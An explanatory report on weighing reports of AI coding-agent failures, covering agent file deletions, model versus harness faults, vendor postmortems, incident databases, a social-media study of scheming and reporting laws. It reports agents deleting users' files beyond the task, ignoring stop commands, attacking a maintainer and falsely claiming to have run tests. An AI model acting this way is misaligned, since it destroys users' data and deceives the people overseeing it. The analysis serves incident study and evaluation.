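Reports of deletions continued after July and varied widely in what they documented. In August, a Reddit user asked Claude Opus 5 to back up a Windows computer and lost a profile folder, the Windows equivalent of a home folder. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* gives the model, the instruction and the exact command.

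Those details suggest that the agent was using a command line that writes the location of users' folders as /c/Users instead of the usual Windows form, C:\Users. It apparently mistook the folder at this unfamiliar path for a misplaced backup and deleted it. The command was aimed at one user's folder, which suggests a smaller loss than the user's claim that the agent had erased "my entire drive".

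The user was anonymous, and the user's report includes no permission settings, full log or confirmation from Anthropic. The agent reportedly explained its action by saying "Sorry, typo." Such an explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a model writes it afterward and may misdescribe what it did. The record of the agent's commands and their results is better evidence.

In November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, lost a year of constitutional law lecture notes and the current syllabus to an AI agent that was supposed to renumber pages. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that the files were later recovered through Dropbox. Baude is a named professional who was warning the public about his own mishap, so there is little reason to doubt the loss.

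It is much harder to tell which model was responsible. The headline and opening refer only to "Claude AI", which could mean any model Anthropic offers. The article came out on 6 November, three days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, so it must be about one of several earlier models. The agent's apology for its "carelessness" doesn't identify the mistake either. An engineer would learn more from the anonymous report about Opus 5, but Baude's is better evidence that the problem affects people outside software development.

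A buyer cannot tell from either case whether Claude models delete files more often than OpenAI's, because the amount of use behind each report is unknown.

### A checklist for a single report

A reader can judge most reports by looking for six things. The more of them a report contains, the more the reader can establish about what happened in that one case.

1. *Which model and version was the agent using?* The report should also give the effort setting and the version of the harness. In November, lasertiger, in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, gave the model as GPT-6 Sol at medium effort and the harness as version 0.166.0 of Codex's command-line tool. A product name is much less informative. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* names Claude Code, which can run several models. Software can also switch models during a job, as may have happened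 in Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*.

2. *What were the settings?* The important ones are the sandbox, the approval policy, auto-review and the operating system. It also helps to know why the user chose them. One person in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* had turned on full access because the agent struggled to create files inside the sandbox, and then lost 240 GB. Users who do this for convenience may not think of themselves as taking a risk.

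3. *What did the user ask for?* The exact words can separate a badly executed clean-up from one that nobody requested. Standing instructions belong in the report too, especially any that stress persistence.

4. *Is there a log?* The most useful log contains every command and its result, starting well before the damage.

5. *Has anyone reproduced the failure?* Another person can rerun the task on a disposable machine with dummy files. A published command makes this easier, and one user in *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* posted the command that had deleted neighbouring folders. A few clean reruns prove little, though, because the same set-up may fail only occasionally.

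6. *Has the developer confirmed it, and what exactly has it confirmed?* A company may confirm that a particular event happened, that this kind of failure exists, or that it has found the cause. OpenAI's statement of 16 July confirmed that GPT-5.6 had deleted users' files and gave the most common cause, but it didn't name the cases that the company had investigated.

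## Telling a fault in the model from a fault in the software around it

Users can document a failure well and still blame the wrong part of the product. They tend to blame the model because it writes the text they read. But other software and hardware also affect that text, and the developer can change them at any time without changing the model.

The harness sends the user's message along with a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). A router may then choose which model or group of servers will answer, and the servers run the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The user sees the resulting command and what it does, but not the steps that led to it.

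| Layer | Example of a fault | What the user notices |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Training has made the model too eager to finish | The agent does things nobody asked for |
| System prompt | An instruction to be brief also limits useful work | The code gets slightly worse |
| Harness | The software discards the model's earlier reasoning | The agent repeats itself and forgets its reasons |
| Serving hardware | The servers miscalculate the next word | Thai characters appear in an English answer |
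| Routing | A different model answers | Quality drops suddenly |
| Permissions | Full-access mode lets a bad command reach the whole disk | Files disappear |
| User's instruction | The user asks for the removal of "unnecessary" files without defining them | The agent deletes files the user wanted |

A single failure can have causes in several layers of the system. Judging by the OpenAI statement that Willison reposted, in most of July's deletions either a correct command or a working sandbox would have saved the files.

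A released model version normally keeps the same weights, so if its results get worse weeks after launch, the cause is probably in the software around it, or users have started giving it harder work. Problems on launch day are harder to trace because developers often change the prompt and harness along with the model.

### Seven weeks of faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had become forgetful, repetitive and less intelligent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Nolan adds that Anthropic's early replies implied users were largely to blame.

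The company's full explanation came on 23 April. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the models:

| Change | Began | Ended | Models affected | Why tests didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default effort | 4 March | 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | They showed a small decline, which Anthropic accepted |
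| Bug that erased earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour |
| Limit on the length of messages | 16 April | 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | The original tests showed no decline |

The effort setting controls how long a model thinks before it acts. On high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent, so the company made it the default. Users soon complained. Anthropic added notices about how to change the setting, but most users kept the default, and the company eventually reversed its decision.

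When a session had been idle for an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. A bug made it do so at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic believes the bug also made users reach their usage limits faster, because its servers had to process the same text again.

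The faulty code passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of software tests, and Anthropic's own staff used it without catching the bug. Two unrelated internal experiments made the bug hard to reproduce, and engineers needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

The length limit allowed the models at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 in a final answer unless the task needed more. Anthropic had tested it for several weeks without seeing a decline. During the investigation, engineers ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic withdrew the limit.

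Anthropic introduced this limit on the day it released Opus 4.7. Anyone who compared the new model's first four days in Claude Code with the old model's work a week earlier would have blamed the new model for a fault in the prompt. Running both models in Claude Code on the same day would have been fairer, because the limit applied to both.

The three changes don't account for every complaint. In *Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates*, StanAngeloff wrote on 6 April that keeping the agent on course had taken more and more written rules since about mid-March. This user had set effort to the maximum, so the lower default can't explain the problem, although the reasoning bug might. Another person in the thread had noticed similar behaviour from Opus 4.6 in Copilot, a coding tool with its own harness. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a fault in Claude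 Code is unlikely to explain that case. None of the three changes can explain a decline in February either, because the earliest began on 4 March.

Several people in the same thread had noticed no change. They may have been right about their own sessions, since the reasoning bug affected only some sessions and users could override the default effort.

Outside measurements also failed to show where the fault lay. Nolan cites the head of a security company whose team measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure suggests a large decline but doesn't show whether the model or the software around it was responsible. Nolan also cites tests by the company Veracode, which found that Opus 4.7 introduced a security flaw in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for the much older Opus 4.1. Those tests compared different models, so they can't show whether Claude Code got worse between February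 and April.

Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models. But all three changes were meant to make Claude Code faster, cheaper to run or less wordy, so these users were right that efforts to make it more efficient had reduced its quality somewhat.

Anthropic has since promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model separately. It also promised to use a more gradual rollout for changes that might reduce intelligence, and to have more of its staff use the exact public version.

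### Faults in Anthropic's servers in 2025

Anthropic had traced similar complaints to its servers the year before. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes a routing error and two faults in how the servers chose each word.

The routing error began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers made the error more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

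Even at the original rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had about a 30% chance of at least one error. But the errors came in clusters, because if one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got a series of bad answers while others got none.

In late August, a configuration error made some servers insert Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. A separate bug sometimes made the servers discard the most likely next word. This depended on unrelated details, such as which calculations had just run, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

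Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation. It opened an investigation in late August and released a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The company's tests had missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but Anthropic didn't immediately connect the increase with that day's change to its servers.

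Anthropic promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. The faults of spring 2026 were in a different layer, and the company's tests again failed to reproduce the problems at first.

### OpenAI's investigation of Codex

Users also complained about Codex around the time OpenAI launched its GPT-5-Codex model on 15 September 2025. OpenAI had seen no decline in its own use or its main product statistics. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team investigated anyway.

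The team first improved the command for sending feedback, so that engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had run it. They were soon sorting through more than 100 reports a day. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same set-up as its customers. It also removed over 60 feature flags (switches that turn parts of the software on or off) to reduce the number of possible causes. A dedicated group then spent a week proposing explanations and testing them one at a time.

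| Possible cause | Finding |
|---|---|
| Older hardware | Slightly worse results in tests, so OpenAI stopped using it |
| Summaries of long conversations | Results worsened each time the agent replaced a conversation with a summary, and more sessions were doing so |
| The tool for editing files | After a failed edit, the model sometimes deleted the file and recreated it, which is risky if something interrupts it |
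| A bug in how the system chose words | The model switched languages mid-sentence, in fewer than 0.25% of sessions |
| Newer versions of the command-line tool | No decline |
| Two months of changes to the prompt | No decline |
| Web search | No decline |

Tibo reports no single large fault that would explain a steady decline. The team attributed the complaints to a combination of smaller faults and changes in behaviour over time, but did not estimate how much of the perceived decline these explain. The language-switching bug was too rare to account for much of it.

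The summaries could have affected many more people. Codex writes one when a conversation has nearly filled the amount of text the model can take in at once. If more sessions reach that point, the average session gets worse even though the model hasn't changed. Tibo also notes that users were connecting more outside tools to Codex and recommends simple set-ups and short, focused conversations.

### When a different model is doing the work

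A user who chooses one model may get work from another. On 26 August 2026, the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost the contents of a home folder during a job that had begun with Claude Fable 5. According to later posts in his thread, *Bad news* (Guillemot, 2026), Fable was no longer running when the deletion happened, although the thread opened with "Fable nuked my entire dev machine".

Guillemot asked Fable 5 for a way to clear temporary files that agents left behind. Fable started a review of its own design, which Guillemot hadn't requested. The review twice triggered a classifier, a program that flags risky requests, and the product switched first to Opus 5 and then to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 wrote a script that was supposed to delete only temporary files. It tested the script by trying to delete the home folder, and the safeguard failed.

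Tom's Hardware put the loss at 700 GB and a week's work, though Guillemot had copies of many files online and could piece together others from the disk. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Claude安全机制大翻车，AI怒删开发者700GB主目录* (2026), reports a different cause, in which the safeguard passed its test but a later clean-up step reused a variable that still held the home folder's location. The session logs survived, so an investigator could use them to check which account is right.

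In a count of deletions by model, this one belongs under Opus 4.8, with a note that the job began under Fable 5. But for someone choosing a product, the switch is part of the risk of selecting Fable 5 in Claude Code. 机器之心 reports complaints that Claude Code stays on the weaker model for the rest of a session, even if later requests are harmless. We don't know whether Fable 5 would have avoided the mistake. To find out, someone would have to restart the job from the point of the switch many times with each model, on a disposable machine.

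Products don't always tell users about such changes. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it visibly redirected some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. It also secretly limited the model's help with developing advanced AI, which it expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). After a day of criticism, Anthropic apologised and agreed to make those limits visible too.

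In February, OpenAI was rerouting some requests for GPT-5.3-Codex as a precaution against misuse. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* promised a notice in all versions of Codex within days, but at first only a test version of the command-line tool had one. In *Ask HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, a user wrote that Codex had suddenly become slower and felt different. The user's detailed logs showed that GPT-5.2 had answered. The safety checks may have caused the switch, but the logs don't show why it happened.

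A broken router can also make a new model seem worse at first than it is. GPT-5 came with a router that chose which version of the model answered each request, and the router failed for much of launch day in August 2025. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the failure made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". OpenAI promised to make it clearer which model was answering, in an announcement that Willison (2025) reposted.

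### How to separate the layers

To find the layer at fault, an evaluator changes one layer, keeps everything else the same, and runs the same tasks many times with each version. Each run should start with identical files, instructions and permissions. The evaluator should also alternate between the two versions, so that a busy hour on the servers affects both equally.

Suppose an old model in an old harness fails 10% of tasks, and a new model in a new harness fails 16%. Two further combinations can show where the increase comes from:

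| Old model, new harness | New model, old harness | Most likely source of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 10% | The harness |
| 10% | 16% | The model |
| 13% | 13% | Both, about equally |
| 10% | 10% | Only the new model and new harness together |

The formula used earlier for comparing two models gives about 490 independent tasks per combination to distinguish a rate of 10% from one of 16%, and about 4,200 tasks per version to detect a fall in the success rate from 60% to 57%. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce the second number.

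Anthropic used this approach to measure how much a computer's memory affects scores on a programming test. It kept the tasks the same, varied the memory up to five times the normal amount, and ran each of 227 problems ten times. Scores rose by about 1.5 percentage points. An evaluator who tested two models on different machines could mistake a gap of that size for a difference between the models.

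Outsiders can rarely run the complete test. They may be able to install an old version of a harness, but they can't choose which server handles their requests or undo the company's routing changes. They also can't see other users' sessions, which would show whether a fault is tied to a particular type of hardware. Anthropic's engineers had much more control, but they still missed the reasoning bug because internal experiments masked it.

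Outsiders can do a simpler version by using the same model in two places. In spring 2026, someone could have run Opus 4.6 on the same tasks in Claude Code and through the API with a fixed harness. Worse results in Claude Code alone would have pointed to a fault in that product, though not to the change that caused it. This comparison would have been less useful in 2025, because the API's servers were faulty. Someone could instead have compared the API with Amazon's service, where the share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18%.

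Changing two layers at once makes such a comparison much weaker. In the thread StanAngeloff started, one person called the decline "a model issue" because other models worked well in Cursor, another coding tool. But that person had changed both the model and the harness, so the better results could have come from either.

### What daily trackers can detect

Public trackers run the same kind of test every day to look for declines. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* reports that MarginLab's tracker gives Claude Code 50 programming tasks a day. The tracker uses Claude Code itself instead of a custom harness, so it tests much the same software that ordinary users have.

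The tracker treats a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 5% of the time:

| Period | Tasks | Smallest significant change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 50 | 13.8 percentage points |
| One week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Four weeks | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

A tracker of this size would almost certainly have missed the effect of Anthropic's length limit. The limit lasted four days, or 200 tasks, and a change has to be about 6 or 7 points to stand out in a sample that small. If the limit lowered the success rate by 3 points, averaging over four weeks would shrink the drop to about 0.4 points. The tracker would have had roughly a three-in-four chance of flagging a 3-point drop that lasted the full four weeks.

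On 6 April, StanAngeloff noted that the tracker's status was "Nominal", meaning it showed no significant decline, although both the lower default effort and the reasoning bug were still affecting users that day. The lower effort may have affected these tasks too little for the tracker to detect. The bug occurred only after a session sat idle for an hour, which is unlikely to happen in an automated test, so running more tasks of the same kind would probably not have revealed it.

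A daily tracker will also raise false alarms. With a 5% significance threshold, it will report about 18 significant changes a year even if nothing changes, and about half will look like declines. A real drop of 20 points would usually show up within a day, but the tracker alone wouldn't show whether the cause was the model, the prompt, the harness or the servers. A second daily test, with the same model in a fixed harness, would help locate the cause. But if the two tests used separate sets of 50 tasks, the gap between their results on a single day would have to be about 20 points to be significant.

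## Incident databases, public counts and mandatory reports

In the months after a release, several organisations collect reports of a model's failures and count them. News stories often cite these totals as evidence that AI is becoming more dangerous. Each total depends on which events the organisation accepts and what it treats as a single event.

### How the databases gather and sort cases

Editors at the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive, write a short record of each incident and attach news articles and other documents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) lists five questions for editors to ask: whether there was a specific event, whether they can identify an AI system, whether that system helped to cause the event, whether there was harm or a near miss, and whether at least one source supports the essential facts. The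 harm can be minor, but it must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. Editors record public allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

These rules exclude much of the best evidence about agents. A failure confined to a test normally doesn't count. If a study reports a pattern without identifying individual events, editors file it as an "issue" rather than an incident. A study of thousands of sessions could therefore add less to the incident count than one newspaper story.

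The OECD's monitor relies on software instead of editors. OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps, which run every day. First, a commercial service processes over 150,000 news articles and groups those about the same event. A small language model then discards events that seem irrelevant. A larger one sorts the rest into incidents, in which AI led to actual harm, and hazards, in which it plausibly could. A third model writes the title and summary from three of the articles, and determines whether the event belongs with one already in the monitor.

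OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* gives a combined total of about 17,048 incidents and hazards, so the number of harmful events is lower. Hazards can be little more than opinions. For example, the entries added in September 2026 include a bank chief executive's warning about AI and an argument over whether AI could crash the price of Bitcoin.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the AIID's records by cause, type of risk and severity, and covers 1,600 of them, according to MIT's *How is AI harming us?*. This makes the archive easier to search, but the tracker doesn't collect its own cases, so it lacks any incident that the AIID's editors never recorded.

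Severity is especially hard to classify. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a trial in which two expert reviewers independently rated 10 incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Several language models matched the reviewers' final verdicts at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other. The trial doesn't establish that the tracker's severity ratings are reliable, because the reviewers agreed so little and rated only 10 incidents.

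### One failure, several totals

The GPT-5.6 Sol deletions show how much the totals depend on these methods:

| Source | What it counts | Number for the July deletions |
|---|---|---|
| AIID | Events that meet the editors' tests | 2 |
| OECD | Groups of news articles that software judges to be about the same event | 1 |
| eWeek | Developers it named | 3 |
| OpenAI | Reports it had investigated by 16 July | "A handful" |

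The AI Incident Database has one record for Shumer's lost files and another, *Incident 1672*, for Lemos's database. Both records are based on the same four articles. *Incident 1672* adds that the project's test settings reportedly pointed to the live database, so the user's own set-up contributed to the loss.

Kudish, the third developer whom eWeek named, doesn't appear to have a record in the AIID. His loss would fit the archive's definition of a variant, a separate event with the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Editors usually group variants under the first incident instead of listing them separately. This keeps the archive readable, but a hundred similar deletions might add very little to the total.

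In a count of OECD entries, each entry has the same weight, however many incidents it covers. One entry covers all the Sol deletions, OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) covers a single company's loss, and OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* covers a news story about more than 300 separate incidents in July.

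Software can also group articles about different events. A September entry combines a security breach by OpenAI's agents with a copyright lawsuit over news articles. The monitor can also split one event into several, because it adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. OpenAI explained the cause of the deletions six days after Shumer's post, so articles about the explanation could have become a separate event.

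### How long an entry takes

The OECD's software looks at events from one to four days earlier, so a widely covered failure can appear within the week. The AIID's editors take longer, and the delay varies. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records that the AIID added from May to July 2026, ending with number 1618. The two Sol records are numbers 1671 and 1672, so editors added them in August or later, at least 22 days after Shumer's loss and at least 19 days after Lemos's.

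In another record in the list, an agent tried to delete the emails of a research director at Meta on 23 February, despite commands to stop. The record's number comes after that of an event on 4 June, so it was probably added to the archive more than three months after the incident.

AIID records carry the date of the event, which hides these delays. Only 56 of the 148 records have dates in May, June or July. A chart of incidents by date made at the end of July would have shown no Sol deletions, while the same chart made a few months later would show two. The most recent months on such a chart tend to look quieter than they were, just when people are trying to judge a new model.

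Editors' choices also affect the totals. Fifteen of the 148 records concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake videos around an election there and looked for earlier cases. That is more than the 11 in the category for agents and cybersecurity. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

### What news coverage leaves out

According to *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026), news-based incident databases favour sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent harm that is gradual or widely spread. For example, newspapers would probably cover an agent that wiped a well-known founder's computer. They would cover few cases of an agent falsely telling a developer that it had run tests, even though thousands of such cases may do more damage in total.

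Failures that users repair quickly are also likely to be missing. A developer who restores lost files from a backup in ten minutes has little reason to contact a journalist. The AIID's editors prefer official documents and independent reporting, but they can accept a first-hand social media post when it is the only direct evidence.

The 11 agent and cybersecurity records from May to July contain little about the ordinary risk of using an agent. Several involve criminals who used AI to attack other people. Only one, on the attempt to delete the Meta director's emails, describes an agent trying to destroy its own user's data.

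News articles also tend to omit technical details an engineer would need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that existing reporting processes are insufficient for understanding agent incidents, and gives users' prompts as an example of useful information. The AIID's summary of Shumer's case names the model, the harness and the Ultra setting, but it describes the job as "a cleanup task" without giving Shumer's exact instruction.

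### Searching social media directly

To avoid relying on news reports, researchers at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a British think tank, searched the social network X for screenshots and shared conversations. They were looking for scheming, defined as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with those of the user or developer. Their paper, *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), also counts "scheming-related" behaviour, which may involve only a conflicting goal or only concealment, so an agent that openly ignores an instruction can count.

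The search ran from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026. It covered posts that mentioned AI, used words suggesting scheming or a strong reaction such as shock, and included an image or a link to a conversation.

| Stage | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Posts collected | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a first screening | 183,420 |
| Posts that scored at least 5 out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents after removal of duplicates | 698 |

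A cheap language model screened the posts first, with instructions to keep doubtful cases. The study often calls the remaining 183,420 posts transcripts or incident reports, but most contained no convincing evidence of anything.

Claude Opus 4.6 then read each post and its images and scored it from 0 to 9. A score of 5 requires clear evidence of behaviour that looks misaligned or covert, and scheming-related behaviour has to be a more plausible explanation than an ordinary error. A post can still score 5 if the evidence is partial or the behaviour is minor. The model's instructions were to choose the lower score when in doubt.

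To remove duplicates, the researchers first grouped posts with similar descriptions. They then merged groups that involved the same product and type of action within 60 days, if their texts were similar enough. Finally, they checked 14 viral incidents by hand. This procedure could merge two separate deletions or count one deletion twice, so 698 is approximate.

Most of the incidents only just qualified. Of the total, 516 (74%) scored 5, 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the highest-scoring case, an agent offered a change to matplotlib, a widely used software library. When the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking them.

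The researchers tested the scoring on 52 posts. On the measure MIT used, two experts agreed with each other at 0.70, and Opus 4.6 agreed with their consensus at 0.77. This is good agreement, but the researchers chose those posts to include examples of each behaviour. In the full search, the 895 qualifying posts were fewer than 1 in 200 of those Opus 4.6 scored. If it wrongly gave a 5 or more to 0.2% of the posts that should have scored lower, about 365 of the 895 would be false alarms.

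Some of the incidents were serious whatever their cause. Claude Code destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Google's coding tool Antigravity erased an entire drive after a user asked it to clear a cache. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that such losses may come from misunderstood instructions rather than scheming. Most of the harm they found was limited or easy to reverse.

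### Does the rise mean that agents got worse?

The researchers found 65 incidents in the first 32 days of the search and 319 in the last 32, or 4.9 times as many. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7, from 31,159 to 53,449, and posts that mentioned AI with a negative reaction grew by a factor of 1.3.

The increase is far too large to be chance. A general rise in posting about AI can't alone explain it, because incidents should then have risen about as fast as the other posts. A change of scorer can't explain it either, because the study used Opus 4.6 throughout.

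Growth in the use of agents could still explain the whole increase. If people gave agents 4.9 times as many tasks at the end of the period as at the start, and the failure rate and users' willingness to post stayed the same, incidents would rise from 65 to 319. Those 254 extra incidents would add less than 1% to the 31,159 posts in the benchmark. The benchmark consists almost entirely of other material, so it is a poor measure of how much people use agents.

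The comparison also can't rule out a change in what people choose to post. The benchmark would reflect a greater willingness to complain about AI, but it might not reflect a greater willingness to post a convincing record of what an agent did. Most incidents had the lowest qualifying score, so slightly fuller screenshots could make many more posts qualify.

Several modest changes would together be enough to raise the count almost fivefold, even if the agents' failure rate stayed the same. If use doubled, the share of affected users who posted rose by half, and the share of posts with good enough evidence rose by 63%, the count would be 2 × 1.5 × 1.63 = 4.9 times as high.

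Shaffer Shane and colleagues say that wider use or changes in reporting could account for the rise. Several new agent products came out during the search, including OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework released in November 2025. The researchers also note that they lack the denominator, the number of interactions in which a model could have schemed but didn't.

The rise is still useful to a government deciding how much to spend on monitoring, because the number of well-documented cases grew quickly whatever the reason. It is much less useful for deciding whether a new model is safer than the old one.

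### The count for July 2026

CLTR has continued the work as the Loss of Control Observatory, with funding from the UK government's AISI. The Observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, nearly twice as many as in June, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). An anonymous online summary, *UK Report Reveals Sharp Rise in AI Loss of Control Incidents*, gives the July figure as 306, an increase of 93.67%, which implies 158 in June.

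July looks less exceptional next to the earlier study. July's 306 incidents amount to 9.9 a day, compared with 10.0 a day in the study's last 32 days and about 5.3 a day in June. If the method stayed the same, the daily count roughly halved between early March and June and then returned to its earlier level, which a steady worsening of AI models wouldn't produce.

July also had major releases and heavy publicity. The month included the launch of GPT-5.6 Sol, the file deletions, and a security test in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The publicity probably prompted more reports of other incidents.

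A 25% increase in use and a 55% increase in the share of affected users who post would together be enough to raise the count by 94%. How much each factor actually contributed is unknown. The Observatory's figures are a minimum, because they include only incidents that someone noticed, recognised as important and described on X. Eastern Eye reports that software developers posted most of this year's cases, so the count may be of little use for judging agents in hospitals or law firms.

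The Observatory also reported that a growing proportion of incidents were more severe because of the deception or misalignment involved, though most did no significant harm. Publicity could raise this proportion too, if it encourages people to post their most alarming examples.

Even so, social media yielded far more cases than the news did. The Observatory's June and July totals add up to 464, while the AIID added 11 records on agents and cybersecurity in the three months to the end of July. The two use different definitions, and some of those 11 records concern earlier events, but such a large gap suggests most agent failures never reach an archive of news stories.

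### Counts by model and by amount of use

Anyone judging a new model would want incidents separated by model and by the number of days since release. The main results of *Scheming in the wild* don't include such a breakdown, and neither do the accounts of the July figures.

The AIID comes closer, because its records carry the date of the event and often name the model. The dates place the two Sol incidents one and four days after release. But two records are too few to show a trend, and many articles don't identify the model. Even the developer is unknown for almost half the incidents in MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*. OpenAI is named most often, at 14%, followed by Meta at 10%. Both companies have very many users, so their shares don't show that their products are more dangerous.

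Dividing the number of incidents by the amount of use, as other industries do, corrects for growth in use. According to the AI Incident Database, aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. A plain count of deaths would miss much of that improvement because people fly much more now.

The OECD compares its count of incidents with the volume of all AI news, not with how much AI is used, and points out that incidents have fallen as a share of that news. That share could fall even while harm was increasing, if coverage of other AI topics, such as new products and share prices, grew faster.

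Mengesha and colleagues propose a better way to use public data. The analyst begins with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For the Sol deletions, the question might be, "How many of the tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol ran in full-access mode each month deleted files that the user wanted to keep?"

The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for two periods and compares their growth. If harm grows faster than exposure, harm per use is rising. The result falls into one of four categories:

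| | Use is growing | Use is shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| Harm per use is rising | Escalating | Concentrating |
| Harm per use is falling | Mitigating | Receding |

If the estimates are too uncertain to show whether the incident rate rose or fell, the analyst calls the trend unclassifiable. The Observatory's July count belongs in this category. Suppose an analyst could estimate agent use in June and in July, each to within a factor of 2. If the two errors were independent, growth in use would be uncertain by a factor of 2^√2, or about 2.7. Incidents rose by a factor of only 1.94, so the analyst couldn't tell whether the rate had gone up or down. The method works better when both estimates have the same bias, because much of it then cancels out.

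Mengesha and colleagues applied the method to chatbots and self-harm, not to agents. They asked how often AI systems encourage suicidal thoughts, or fail to discourage them, when American users seek support. They found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. But some of the 12 were summaries of many cases, including a statement from OpenAI about its users, so they estimated that the 12 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 cases of harm. The number of entries rose sixfold, while the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because a company had disclosed a number.

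No comparable calculation for agents seems to exist. OpenAI could answer the question about Sol from its own records, since it knows how many tasks people run in Codex.

### What developers must report by law

Several laws now require AI developers to report certain failures to the authorities, but the thresholds are so high that an ordinary file deletion is very unlikely to meet them.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Does an ordinary file deletion qualify? |
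|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic harm, or certain security breaches and losses of control | 15 days | The state's Office of Emergency Services | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and losses of control | 72 hours | State authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses "systemic risk" | Without undue delay | The EU's AI Office | Very unlikely |
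| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A serious incident with a "high-risk" system, such as some used in hiring or education | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | National authorities | Very unlikely |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Neither Shumer's lost files nor a small company's lost database meets any of these conditions.

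The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Its reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but Mengesha and colleagues describe both laws as covering only a handful of developers and a narrow set of extreme events.

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If the audits cover ordinary failures, an auditor with access to a developer's records could check a claim such as "extremely rarely" against the number of tasks.

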